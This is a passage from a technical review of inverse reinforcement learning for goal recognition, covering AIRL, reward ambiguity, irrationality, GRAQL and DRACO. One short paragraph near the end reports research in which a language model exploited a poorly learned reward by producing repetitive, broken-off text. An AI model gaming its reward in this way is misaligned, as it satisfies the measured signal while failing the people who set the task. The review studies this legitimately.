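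At the optimum, D is 0.5 for every action in every state, so the discriminator can no longer separate the two sources. But f equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities, which is also the advantage, the amount by which an action's value exceeds the value of the state. A related method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), doesn't give the discriminator this fixed form. Its ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere and leaves only the policy.

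The advantage is a poor reward to carry into a new environment, since it rewards each action for being what the demonstrator would have done in the old one. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g, which does not denote the goal here, depends only on the current state. The remaining terms, called shaping terms, can account for the value of being closer to the target. g recovers the true reward up to a constant, and h recovers the value of each state, when three conditions hold: actions have deterministic results, the true reward depends only on the state, and the environment meets a technical condition on how its states connect. Without such restrictions, many different rewards explain the same behaviour equally well.

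AIRL yields a policy, an advantage and an estimated reward. A recogniser can use the policy directly, as Elhadad and colleagues do, without planning with the reward.

### The case for learning a reward

A recogniser needs a policy for each goal, and the main argument for learning a reward first is that the recogniser can then replan when the environment changes. If a road closes, it can keep the reward, update the map and compute new policies. Ziebart and colleagues point out that one closure can change the best action throughout a road network, so a system that learns action probabilities directly would need examples for every combination of destination and closure. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes Ng and Russell's argument from 2000 that a reward function is often a much more compact description of behaviour than a policy.

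Fu and colleagues tested replanning in simulation. In one task, an agent learned from demonstrations in a small maze where it had to go around the left side of a wall to reach the target. In the test, it had to go around the right side. Only new policies trained on AIRL's state-only reward consistently reached the target. The policy GAIL learned by imitation still followed the old path, which was now blocked.

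In another task, the demonstrator was a four-legged robot running forwards, and the test disabled two of its legs. A policy trained on the state-only reward learned to crawl and scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward and −59 for the copied policy. When nothing changed between training and test, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well. In some of these unchanged tasks, restricting the reward to states lowered AIRL's score, for example from 1,840 to 892 on a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah.

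The demonstrators in these tests were programs trained on a known reward, and evidence from human demonstrators is weaker. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (Zhao and Liang, 2022) adapted AIRL to taxi routes in Shanghai. The adapted model predicted routes better than conventional route-choice models and other imitation-learning methods, even for destinations absent from the training data, but the road network stayed the same. In their review, Tran and colleagues found only limited evidence on how well learned rewards predict responses to actual interventions, such as tolls or closures, or transfer to other networks.

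A comparison on ships shows how much accuracy can be lost by learning a reward. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) used 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They divided the sea into hexagonal cells about 7 kilometres wide and trained several models to predict a ship's next move from its position, destination and vessel type, and from the ice and weather. They tested the models on ships that were not in the training data. They also froze each learned reward, trained a new agent on it and measured how often that agent reached the destination.

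| Model | Mean log-likelihood per move | Equivalent probability of the actual move | New agent reaches the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random valid moves | −1.90 | 0.15 | 9% |
| Linear reward (maximum causal entropy) | −1.76 | 0.17 | 18% (peak 39%) |
| AIRL, single reward f | −1.49 | 0.23 | 59% |
| AIRL, state-only reward g with shaping | −1.43 | 0.24 | 81% |
| Behavioural cloning | −1.26 | 0.28 | no reward |
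| Recurrent network using the voyage so far | −0.82 | 0.44 | no reward |

The copied policies predict moves better than any of these rewards, but they cannot supply a reward for training a new agent. The linear reward worked badly for this because the new agent learned to loiter in high-reward areas instead of finishing the voyage. Agents trained on GAIL's discriminator, which in theory should be useless as a reward, reached the destination 62 per cent of the time, about as often as those trained on the single AIRL reward.

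Rewards that predicted the next move well could still produce unrealistic voyages. When Vaidheeswaran and colleagues generated complete routes from the rewards, the linear reward gave the most realistic paths, while the single AIRL reward gave paths 12 to 14 times too long. A recogniser that computes likelihoods from such a reward could badly misjudge which routes a ship could still take.

None of these figures measures goal recognition, since every model was given the destination as input. The recurrent network's lead might shrink in goal recognition. If it predicts well partly because it has learned that ships tend to hold their course, that raises the likelihood of every destination by a similar factor, which cancels out in Bayes' rule.

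### A direct test on a road network

In an early attempt to combine IRL with recognising where someone is going, Tastan, Chang and Sukthankar (2012) learned how opponents move in first-person shooter video games in order to intercept them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Human Behavior Modeling for Goal Recognition* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2018) later tested the idea on a road map of Chicago with 933 junctions and 2,950 road segments.

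In the task, a person in a simulated environment tries to reach one of three destinations, and a defender with limited resources tries to delay the journey by blocking roads. The defender has to infer the destination to know which roads to block. The person may change destination on the way.

Zeng and colleagues cut the recorded journeys wherever the destination changed and applied maximum-entropy IRL separately to the pieces for each destination. The reward features were the distance to the destination and the x and y map coordinates. They computed Q-values and a Boltzmann policy from each reward.

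The recogniser is a particle filter with 600 particles, each representing a guess about the person's position and destination. At every step, each particle moves according to the policy for its destination and has a 1 per cent chance of switching to another destination. Particles near the observed position gain weight, and each destination's probability is its share of the total weight. To make the task harder, the researchers hid the person's position one time in five.

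The defender uses these probabilities to choose which roads to block, and the recogniser then recomputes the Q-values on the changed network. In one case, the defender blocked the road from junction 572 to 573. The move to 573 still had the highest Q-value, but its advantage over the alternatives shrank, and four of them became more attractive. The recogniser could therefore anticipate a detour without having seen anyone take it.

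The test data consisted of 100 journeys with an average of 20.65 steps, and in about 19 per cent of them the person changed destination. Zeng and colleagues compared the learned weights with two sets that experts had chosen:

| Weights | Distance | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, destination 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Learned, destination 2 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Learned, destination 3 | 0.8867 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
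| Hand-set, version 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hand-set, version 2 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The recogniser reacted fastest with the learned weights, which also gave the best precision, recall and F-measure at the end of the journeys. The paper plots these results but doesn't give numerical values. In one journey, when the person switched from destination 1 to destination 3 at step 8, the recogniser quickly detected the change and stayed correct until the end. In a scenario with one change of destination, the learned weights also helped the defender lengthen the person's route more than either hand-set version did.

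These results are weak evidence for IRL, mainly because the hand-set weights it was compared with were poor. One set almost ignores distance, and the other has the opposite sign from the learned weights on both coordinates. Zeng and colleagues did not test a recogniser that assumes shortest paths, a planner-based recogniser, or a policy trained to imitate the same journeys. The experiment therefore shows that learned weights can beat badly chosen ones, but not that learning a reward beats simpler alternatives. It also does not isolate the benefit of replanning, since the versions with hand-set weights recomputed their policies too.

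The training and test journeys came from the same group of people, and the paper does not state whether the 100 test journeys were among those used to learn the weights. If they were, the learned version had an unfair advantage.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that their reward could extend to unvisited areas or other maps. Distance to the destination could carry over, but the coordinates cannot, because a positive weight on x rewards being further along one axis of this map, and on another map the destination may lie in the opposite direction. A new destination on the same map would also need its own demonstrations, because each destination has its own weights. Ziebart and colleagues' features, such as road type and turns, are much better suited to transfer.

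The reported weights also have problems. The weights on distance are positive, so the formula as printed rewards staying far from the destination. The researchers may have reversed the sign of the feature without reporting it. The value 0.8867 appears both as a weight and as the precision for destination 3, which suggests a copying error.

### Related work from 2025 and 2026

*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) links IRL and goal inference in theory by treating the goal as the unknown part of the reward. If every goal g has a reward r_g, IRL only has to find the goal whose maximum-entropy distribution over runs is closest to the demonstrator's. For a single observed run, this is the goal with the highest likelihood, so goal recognition with equal priors is a special case of IRL. However, the paper aims to imitate the demonstrator, whereas a recogniser usually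 has to identify the goal before the run is complete.

Researchers on self-driving cars use IRL for related tasks. *SocialTraj* (2025) represents a driver's trade-off between safety, efficiency and comfort as a single angle, and updates a probability distribution over that angle as the car moves. *GoIRL* (2025) infers a policy on a coarse grid around a vehicle and uses it to generate several possible future paths, each with a probability. Their outputs are a driving style and a set of paths, not a goal, so their accuracy does not directly measure how well IRL recognises goals.

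### Separating the task from personal style

A reward learned from several people can mix their goal with their individual preferences about how to reach it. If most of the people who walk to the grocery store go through the park because they enjoy it, the learned reward may include the park as part of the goal. A recogniser would then misjudge the goal of a newcomer who takes a different route.

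Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, split the reward for each strategy i into two parts:

R_i(s, a) = R_0(s, a) + α_i · S_i(s, a)

R_0 is the reward for the task, which all demonstrators share, and S_i is the reward for the strategy, weighted by α_i. R_0 and S_i are neural networks trained with AIRL's discriminator. A penalty on the size of S_i pushes everything the demonstrators have in common into R_0. The "goal" in the paper's title is this shared task, and the method does not choose among candidate goals.

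Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum balanced on a cart, with 20 strategies such as leaning slightly left or right, and on a hopping robot with two strategies. Across runs of varying quality, the correlation between the learned and true task rewards was 0.998 for the pendulum and 0.943 for the hopper. It was 0.51 and 0.89 for ordinary AIRL, whose learned reward mixed the task with some of the strategies. For the pendulum's strategy rewards, the average correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.64 for AIRL trained on each strategy separately.

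The researchers then asked ten students to guide a robot arm through three table-tennis strokes: push, slice and topspin. After 30 minutes of training per stroke, the robot hit 83 per cent of the balls fed to it. It returned 90 per cent with topspin, its best stroke. The task reward was higher for the successful demonstrations (1.48 on average) than for copies that the researchers had altered so that the ball was not returned (1.28).

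This separation could let a recogniser use only the shared reward for a stranger and add individual style for a familiar person. But Chen and colleagues gave the method a label for the strategy in each demonstration. Records of everyday behaviour rarely have such labels, and inferring them adds another source of error.

One can also mistake differences in agents' circumstances for differences in their preferences. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues added to AIRL a learned description of each ship, inferred from three of its other voyages. With the rest of the model unchanged, the average log-likelihood per move worsened from −1.49 to −1.62. An older implementation of the same idea reached −1.29, but agents trained on its reward performed erratically.

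The ships behaved differently mostly because they served different routes, and most of the variation between them disappeared once the researchers accounted for the route. The learned descriptions largely repeated facts about the ships that the model already had, and hiding those facts from the model did not make the descriptions helpful. The clearest remaining difference was speed, which the model could not use because its actions covered only direction.

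## What observed behaviour leaves undetermined about rewards

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues could trace the differences between ships to their routes because the data included the routes. Often the data contain nothing that distinguishes one explanation of behaviour from another, and more data of the same kind will not help. An IRL method still returns a reward function, but many others also fit the data.

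### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

The simplest change to rewards that behaviour cannot reveal is adding a constant to every step. If each step earns one extra unit and the process never ends, every course of action gains the same total, so the actor has no reason to behave differently. If the run ends at the goal, the extra unit does matter, because it rewards taking longer. If the recogniser assumes only that the actor is optimal, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because no action is better than another.

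The scale of the rewards is also uncertain. Doubling all rewards leaves the best action unchanged. For a Boltzmann-rational actor, it has the same effect as doubling β, so behaviour determines only the product of β and the reward scale.

Potential-based shaping is less obvious. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for every step from s to s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

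The potential Φ must be zero wherever a run ends. Over a whole run, the potential of each intermediate state cancels, because it is added when the actor arrives and subtracted when the actor leaves. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, which is the same for every run from that state.

Suppose a person can walk from home to the grocery directly or through the park. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potentials be 4 for home, 10 for the park and 0 for the grocery.

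| Step | Original reward R | Shaped reward R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Home to park | 2 | 2 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 7 |
| Park to grocery | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
| Home to grocery | 10 | 10 + 0 − 4 = 6 |

Under R, the park route is worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 and the direct route is worth 10. Under R′, they are worth 7 and 6. The park route is worth one unit more in both cases, so with β = 1 the person takes it with probability 0.73. But under R the person wants groceries and mildly enjoys the park, while under R′ the person wants to reach the park and gains nothing by going on to the grocery.

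Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogued changes to rewards that leave behaviour the same, including one that involves chance. Only an action's expected reward affects the choice, so reward can move between the action's possible results as long as the average stays the same. If the top pan in a cupboard is a frying pan nine times out of ten, a cook who values getting a frying pan at 1 and any other pan at 0 will make the same choice about opening it as a cook who values opening it at 0.9 whatever is inside. The reward for steps that cannot happen can take any value without affecting behaviour.

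Data may also lack variation, as in the earlier example of two equally long routes to the grocery. The same problem arises when two features always occur together. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for two goals that lead to the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere.

An agent that always finds the red cross may be seeking red things, crosses or only red crosses. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately created this ambiguity by training 108 agents to find an object of a fixed colour and shape in small mazes. Most of the agents then had a second round of training with another object. To find out what the agents were seeking, the researchers put two objects in each maze, often in combinations new to the agent, and recorded which one it reached first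 in 100 runs per pair.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents still valued features of their first object after training on the second. Their preferences were consistent enough that a Boltzmann rule with one score per object correctly predicted the more frequent choice for 90 per cent of the pairs held out when fitting the scores. An observer could therefore learn these preferences, but only by watching the agents outside the training mazes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a similar theoretical result by Cao and colleagues from 2021, that combining behaviour from several environments reduces ambiguity about rewards.

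### When the ambiguity harms goal recognition

According to Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. A goal recogniser needs the likelihood of the observed steps, which depends on the reward only through the policy. As long as the environment stays the same, rewards that produce the same policy for each goal also produce the same likelihoods, so Bayes' rule gives the same answer. A recogniser that uses R′ misdescribes the person on the way to the grocery but infers the destination just as well. This holds only where the demonstrations determine the policy, which remains uncertain in states that the actor rarely visits.

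A change in the environment can end this agreement. Suppose the park's far gate closes, so anyone who enters the park can go no further. Under R, entering the park is now worth 2 and the direct route 10, so the probability that someone heading for the grocery enters the park falls to 0.0003. Under R′, entering the park is worth 7 and the direct route 6, so the probability stays at 0.73. Suppose also that entering the park has a likelihood of 0.5 under the only other candidate goal. With equal priors, the posterior probability that someone seen entering the park is heading for the grocery is 0.0007 under R and 0.59 under R′.

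The shaping formula would still work here, because it gives −1 each time the agent takes the new step of staying in the park, and these penalties would cancel the inflated reward for arriving. But nobody stayed in the park in the demonstrations, so they provide no evidence for including the penalty in a learned reward. Similarly, if someone rearranges the pans so that the cupboard contains a frying pan only half the time, opening it is worth 0.5 to a cook who wants the pan and still 0.9 to one who likes the cupboard.

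### Separating a reward from irrationality

So far the recogniser has known how the actor turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens if this decision rule is unknown too. They proved that any reward is then compatible with any behaviour. Suppose a recogniser knows for certain that a person always walks to the grocery past the park. All of these explanations fit:

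- The person wants groceries, likes the park and chooses sensibly.
- The person has no preferences and follows this route regardless of reward.
- The person looks only one step ahead, and the reward is 1 for each step on this route and 0 for any other.
- The person hates groceries and parks, and always chooses the worst way to avoid them.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle which reward is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the reward and the decision rule. Applying the rule to the reward takes very little extra code and yields the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a short program can also turn the policy into the explanation without preferences, or into the one with a reward of 1 for every step taken, so both are about as simple as an explanation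 can be. The person who hates groceries differs from the sensible shopper only by two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the decision rule, so those two explanations cannot be separated by simplicity either.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones because it has to include how strong each human bias is and when it applies. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. The whole argument depends on the programming language, since the sensible explanation could be the shortest in a contrived one. They therefore assume a language in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, need only short programs.

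Watching the actor in more environments does not necessarily help, unlike with ordinary IRL ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour. People often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, so they must already share such assumptions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, proposed assuming that the actor decides in the same way across similar tasks, and either is close to optimal or has known rewards in some of the tasks.

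The argument has less force for goal recognition. Demonstrations usually come with a goal label, which rules out the explanation that the person hates groceries and acts against their own preferences. Even without labels, that explanation would not harm recognition, because it predicts the same behaviour as the sensible one. This remains true in a new environment if the decision rule carries over, since the reversed preferences and the reversed decision rule still cancel out. However, a robot that relied on this explanation to help the person would keep them away from the groceries. The explanation that the person has no preferences is a problem for recognition as well, since it offers no way to predict what they will do when the route closes.

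### When the assumed rationality is wrong

Most IRL methods avoid this problem by assuming a decision rule, usually optimality, Boltzmann rationality or maximum causal entropy. People follow none of these exactly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out how far an actor's policy may depart from each rule before the inferred reward is wrong.

Some errors in the assumed decision rule do little damage. A wrong value of β, for example, only rescales the reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines whether a small error in the rule causes a proportionally small error in the reward. A simple calculation shows that it need not. Suppose a path's reward is 20 units lower than the usual path's. A person would therefore never choose it on purpose, but takes it one time in a hundred while distracted.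 Fitting a Boltzmann model with β = 1, which treats the lapse as a choice, gives a difference of only ln 99, or about 4.6 units, less than a quarter of the true value.

As long as nothing changes, the recogniser correctly gives the less-used path a probability of 0.01. If building work then adds 5 units to the usual path, the recogniser raises that probability to 0.6. But the less-used path is still 15 units worse, and the person takes it only when distracted.

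*Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations that compare the correct model of an irrational actor with a model that always assumes Boltzmann rationality. With the correct model, some kinds of irrationality made the reward easier to infer and others made it harder, but these effects were small compared with how much the wrong model worsened the inference. In one example, an actor that can look only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because it cannot see a more distant one. The Boltzmann model infers that the distant reward can't be much larger.

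The inferred reward also depends on which options the actor is assumed to have had. Skalse and Abate cite 2020 work by Freedman and colleagues in which a wrong assumption about those options was sometimes catastrophic for the inferred reward.

### Mistaken beliefs about how the world works

Some apparent irrationality comes from false beliefs. A cook who wrongly thinks the flour is in the left-hand cupboard will open that cupboard first. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assumed that people act nearly optimally for the world as they believe it to be, and estimated a transition function that represents those beliefs.

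One method uses tasks with known rewards to estimate what a person believes about the effects of their actions, by finding the transition function that makes those actions most likely under a Boltzmann policy. With a single task, this can produce an absurd answer, such as a belief that every action leads straight to the target. Using several tasks with different targets prevents this, because one set of beliefs has to explain the actions in all of them. An IRL method can then use the estimated beliefs to infer rewards in new tasks.

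Reddy and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid world with an actor whose beliefs were badly wrong. IRL based on the real transitions failed to recover the reward, while IRL based on the learned beliefs succeeded. Learning the rewards and beliefs together worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first, which fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

The researchers also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players often crashed. Their actions made more sense under a model in which the game ran more slowly than it really did. The researchers then built an assistant that used this model to work out where a player expected the craft to go next. The assistant chose the action that would take the craft there in the real game.

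With the assistant, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. They also took 84 actions per minute instead of 18. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

This is indirect evidence about the players' beliefs, which nobody can observe. The assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which may have made landing easier even if the estimated beliefs were wrong. Reddy and colleagues did not compare this assistant with one that only slowed the craft.

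A goal recogniser could use the same idea by keeping the real transition function as the action model and adding the one the agent believes to the decision model.

### Learning biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the decision rule without specifying the type of mistake the actor makes. They simulated 12 kinds of actor in grid worlds of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which had rewards or penalties. Six always took the action they considered best. Of these, one was optimal, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about the results of its actions, one was underconfident about them, and two were prone to temptation by nearby rewards. The other six were versions of these with Boltzmann noise.

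The decision rule was a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. The researchers trained it in two main ways, each with 8,000 policies from the actor. The first method learned the rule from 7,000 policies with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind the other 1,000. The second method, which had no known rewards, started with a network trained to imitate an optimal actor, then adjusted the rule and the rewards together.

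Shah and colleagues scored an inferred reward by planning with it and measuring the percentage of the maximum true reward that the plan earned. They also tested how well each rule and reward predicted the actor's moves after the walls changed.

| Method | Reward earned, average of 12 actors (%) | Reward earned, optimal actor (%) | Moves predicted after walls changed, optimal actor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
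| Network assumes an optimal actor | 67.0 | 87.3 | 61.3 |
| Network assumes a Boltzmann actor | 79.7 | 73.9 | 59.8 |
| Rule learned from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 62.0 |
| Rule and rewards learned together, optimal start | 86.4 | 88.5 | 63.6 |
| Rule and rewards learned together, no such start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 72.4 |
| Exact calculation in place of the network | 71.9 | 98.1 | 25.7 |

On average, learning the rule beat both fixed assumptions. Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the loss from using an imprecise neural network far outweighs this benefit, because the exact calculation earned 98.1 per cent with the optimal actor. That comparison favours the exact calculation, which earned less than both learned rules on average. With the noisy version of the same actor, it earned only 8.7 per cent, while both learned rules earned about 91 per cent.

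For goal recognition, the last column matters more. Without the optimal start, joint learning found almost worthless rewards but predicted the actor's moves best, even after the walls were moved. The exact calculation found the best reward but predicted moves worst. A recogniser can therefore benefit from a wrong reward and a wrong decision rule, provided it uses them together. High accuracy is hard to reach because several moves are often equally good. The test involved no choice among candidate goals, and all the actors were simulated.

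### Rewards recovered from trained AI models

Researchers can't look up a person's true reward, but they may have a record of the reward used to train an AI model. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, used such known rewards to check IRL. They trained Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, against five different reward models, which are networks that score responses. Without access to those scores, their IRL method compared responses to the same prompts before and after training, and learned a reward that could pick out the trained model's response.

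The learned and true rewards agreed on which of two responses was better in 84 to 88 per cent of cases, and their rank correlation was between 0.81 and 0.89. The researchers then trained new models on the learned rewards. GPT-4, acting as judge, chose the new models' responses over the originals' in 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons, where 50 would mean no preference. In a separate comparison, models trained on the learned reward won 48.1 per cent of the time, and models trained to imitate the original's responses won 38.5 per cent. A method that learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward reached 49.6 per cent, so reproducing the behaviour did not require an explicit reward.

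The conditions favoured IRL. Each answer to a prompt is treated as a single decision, so shaping can only add a constant for each prompt. The training method is also designed to produce the same kind of Boltzmann policy that the IRL method assumes. Even so, the learned reward ranked about one pair in seven in the wrong order.

Different rewards can also agree well with the same behaviour. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) applied IRL to a small language model trained to avoid toxic text. Eight of the rewards they obtained separated toxic from harmless text with F1-scores above 0.8, but some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text.

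*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can learn to exploit a poorly determined reward. The paper estimates a probability distribution over possible rewards from the responses of models trained to be less toxic, and narrows it over five rounds of data. A language model trained on the average reward after the first round exploited it by producing repetitive, broken-off text that avoided toxic words. Training on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward, and the text stayed fluent. A recogniser that plans again after its environment changes runs a similar risk, because planning also favours whatever the learned reward overvalues.

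## Learning one policy for each candidate goal

A recogniser can learn a policy or Q-function for each candidate goal directly, which avoids planning with a learned reward. It then infers the goal whose policy best fits the observed steps. It can learn the policies by practising in a simulator, which produces a model of an efficient learner, or by copying recorded runs, which produces a model of whoever is in the recordings.

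All training happens before the actor appears, with one policy learned for each candidate goal. A kitchen where the actor could make five dishes therefore needs five policies. Once the actor starts moving, the recogniser measures how well each policy agrees with the actor's action in each observed state, then adds up or averages the results for each policy. This usually takes a fraction of a second because no planner has to run.

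If the policies give reliable probabilities, the obvious score for a goal g is the log-likelihood of the observed actions, Σ log π_g(aₜ | sₜ). For a fully observed run, these scores and the goals' priors are enough to compute the posterior with Bayes' rule. GRAQL, DRACO and GRAIL, which also learn one policy for each goal, use other scores but still compute them step by step.

Scoring each step separately makes gaps easy to handle, because the recogniser can skip the missing steps. But the scores then ignore how likely the person was to reach the observed place under each goal. Suppose a camera records a person only once, walking east in the park. Nine in ten trips to the grocery cross the park, but only one in fifty trips to the workplace does, and people in the park are equally likely to walk east whichever place they are heading for. The two goals get the same step score, although being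 in the park favours the grocery by 45 to 1. An exact likelihood would include that evidence, because it sums over the ways the person could have reached the park.

### Simulated practice with Q-learning

GRAQL learns its Q-functions by tabular Q-learning, which stores one number for each pair of state and action. After each practice step from s to s′, it moves the stored value towards the reward just received plus the best value available from s′:

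Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ in s′. The learner starts by acting at random and gradually comes to choose the action with the highest estimated value 99 per cent of the time. At first only the step that reaches the goal gains value, but with practice that value spreads back to earlier steps.

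Amado and colleagues trained each goal's policy for only 500 episodes. Training for 10,000 or 30,000 episodes changed the length of the resulting plans by about 5 per cent, sometimes for the worse. The deciding factor was often whether the learner had reached the goal at all during training. Such a rough model is good enough for a recogniser because it only has to tell the goals apart.

GRAQL has three ways to compare a run with a Q-function. The simplest, MaxUtil, adds up the Q-values of the observed steps. This sum isn't a likelihood, and it favours goals close to the agent. With a reward of 100 and γ = 0.9, a step towards a goal ten steps away has a Q-value of 39, while a step in the wrong direction when the goal is two steps away has a Q-value of 73. Amado and colleagues chose candidate goals that were close to one another, which limits this bias in their tests.

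The other two measures first turn Q-values into a policy. The paper calls the rule a softmax, but its formula divides each Q-value by the total for that state, without exponentials. The resulting policy is nearly uniform. For example, if the goal is one square up and one to the right, the fully learned Q-values are 90 for each of the two useful moves and 72.9 for each of the two useless ones. Each useful move then has a probability of 0.28, and each useless one 0.22.

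One of these measures, the divergence point, is the first step at which the actor takes an action that a goal's policy gives a probability of 0.1 or less. A later divergence point means the goal fits better. Flat policies rarely give any action so low a probability, so several goals can remain tied.

The third measure is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It treats the observations as a policy π_O that gives each observed action a probability of 1. The formula in the paper, which Amado and colleagues also print in the conference version, includes only the observed actions:

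Σ π_g(aₜ | sₜ) log [π_g(aₜ | sₜ) / π_O(aₜ | sₜ)]

Since π_O is 1 for these actions, each term is p log p, where p is the probability of the observed action under the goal's policy. This is zero at p = 1 and lowest at p = 1/e, or about 0.37. GRAQL picks the goal with the smallest distance, so under the printed formula it would pick a goal that gives the observed action a probability of 0.4 over one that gives it 0.9.

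A true KL divergence sums over all the actions in each observed state, including those the actor did not take. The actions not taken need a small positive probability under π_O, because otherwise the divergence would be infinite. With two actions and a probability of 0.01 for the one not taken, the distance is correctly smaller for the goal that gives the observed action a probability of 0.9 (0.14) than for the goal that gives it 0.4 (2.09).

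The printed formula can still rank goals correctly if their policies spread probability fairly evenly across actions, because a higher p always gives a smaller distance when p is below 0.37. Good test results are therefore not enough to tell which version of the formula the program used.

### GRAQL against the planner

The 210 test problems came from block-stacking, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle and navigation on a grid. Each domain had ten basic problems with four candidate goals. Each problem had seven versions, five with optimal behaviour at different levels of observability and two in which the actor made a two-step detour and then had to recover. The planner in this table of F1-scores is Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method.

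| Behaviour | Domain | Summed Q-values | KL | Divergence point | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal, average of five levels | Blocks | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| | Hanoi | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| | Grid | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Detour, half the steps observed | Blocks | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| | Hanoi | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| | Grid | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
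| Detour, all steps observed | Blocks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| | Hanoi | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| | Grid | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

Amado and colleagues report better performance in noisy environments. The table supports this for summed Q-values in two of the three domains, but the planner beats all three measures on the grid when half the steps are missing. Its precision (0.64 against 0.50) and recall (0.90 against 0.50) are both higher than those of summed Q-values and KL, so returning extra goals does not explain its lead. KL is ahead again when every step is visible.

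No measure is best in every domain and condition. KL does best on the grid when behaviour is optimal, but in block-stacking its score falls from 1.00 to 0.40 when the researchers delete half the steps of a run with a detour. Someone choosing a measure would therefore need to know in advance how the actor behaves. Each domain and condition has ten problems, so small differences in score are weak evidence that one measure is better than another.

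GRAQL can also work with incomplete records. If only states are recorded, it assumes the agent took the best action in each one. If only actions are recorded, it assumes each was taken in the most favourable state in which it would be optimal. The assumption about states fails on the grid, where every move is optimal in about half the states. Precision there was 0.23, about what random guessing among four goals would give.

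Training the Q-functions takes more computation than a single planner run for each goal, but it happens only once. If a simulator exists, training also removes the need for an expert to write an action model. In these experiments, the simulator ran on hand-written planning domains, although GRAQL had no direct access to them.

### Neural policies for images and robot arms

A table of Q-values cannot have an entry for every position of a robot arm, because the arm's joints can take infinitely many positions. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2025) presents DRACO, which replaces the table with neural networks, which can treat similar states alike. In DRACO's grid tests, the network's input was an image of the grid.

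For each goal, DRACO uses actor-critic training with two networks. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from each state. If an action leads to more reward than the critic estimated, training makes the actor more likely to choose it. The reward is the negative of the distance to the goal, so the actor gets feedback even before it first reaches the goal. For recognition, DRACO normally keeps only the actor, because its output is easy to compare with the observed agent's actions.

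When movements are continuous, an actor's action almost never exactly matches the one a policy would choose, so DRACO measures how far apart the two are. Its main measure is based on the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. In practice, DRACO draws an action from the goal's policy, sums its differences from the observed action across coordinates, and averages these sums over the run.

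Suppose an arm moves by (0.5, 0, 0). If the policy for goal A outputs (0.4, 0.1, 0) and the policy for goal B outputs (−0.3, 0.2, 0), their distances from the actual move are 0.2 and 1.0. DRACO turns distances into probabilities with a softmin, which makes each goal's score proportional to e^(−distance). With equal priors, goal A's probability is 0.69.

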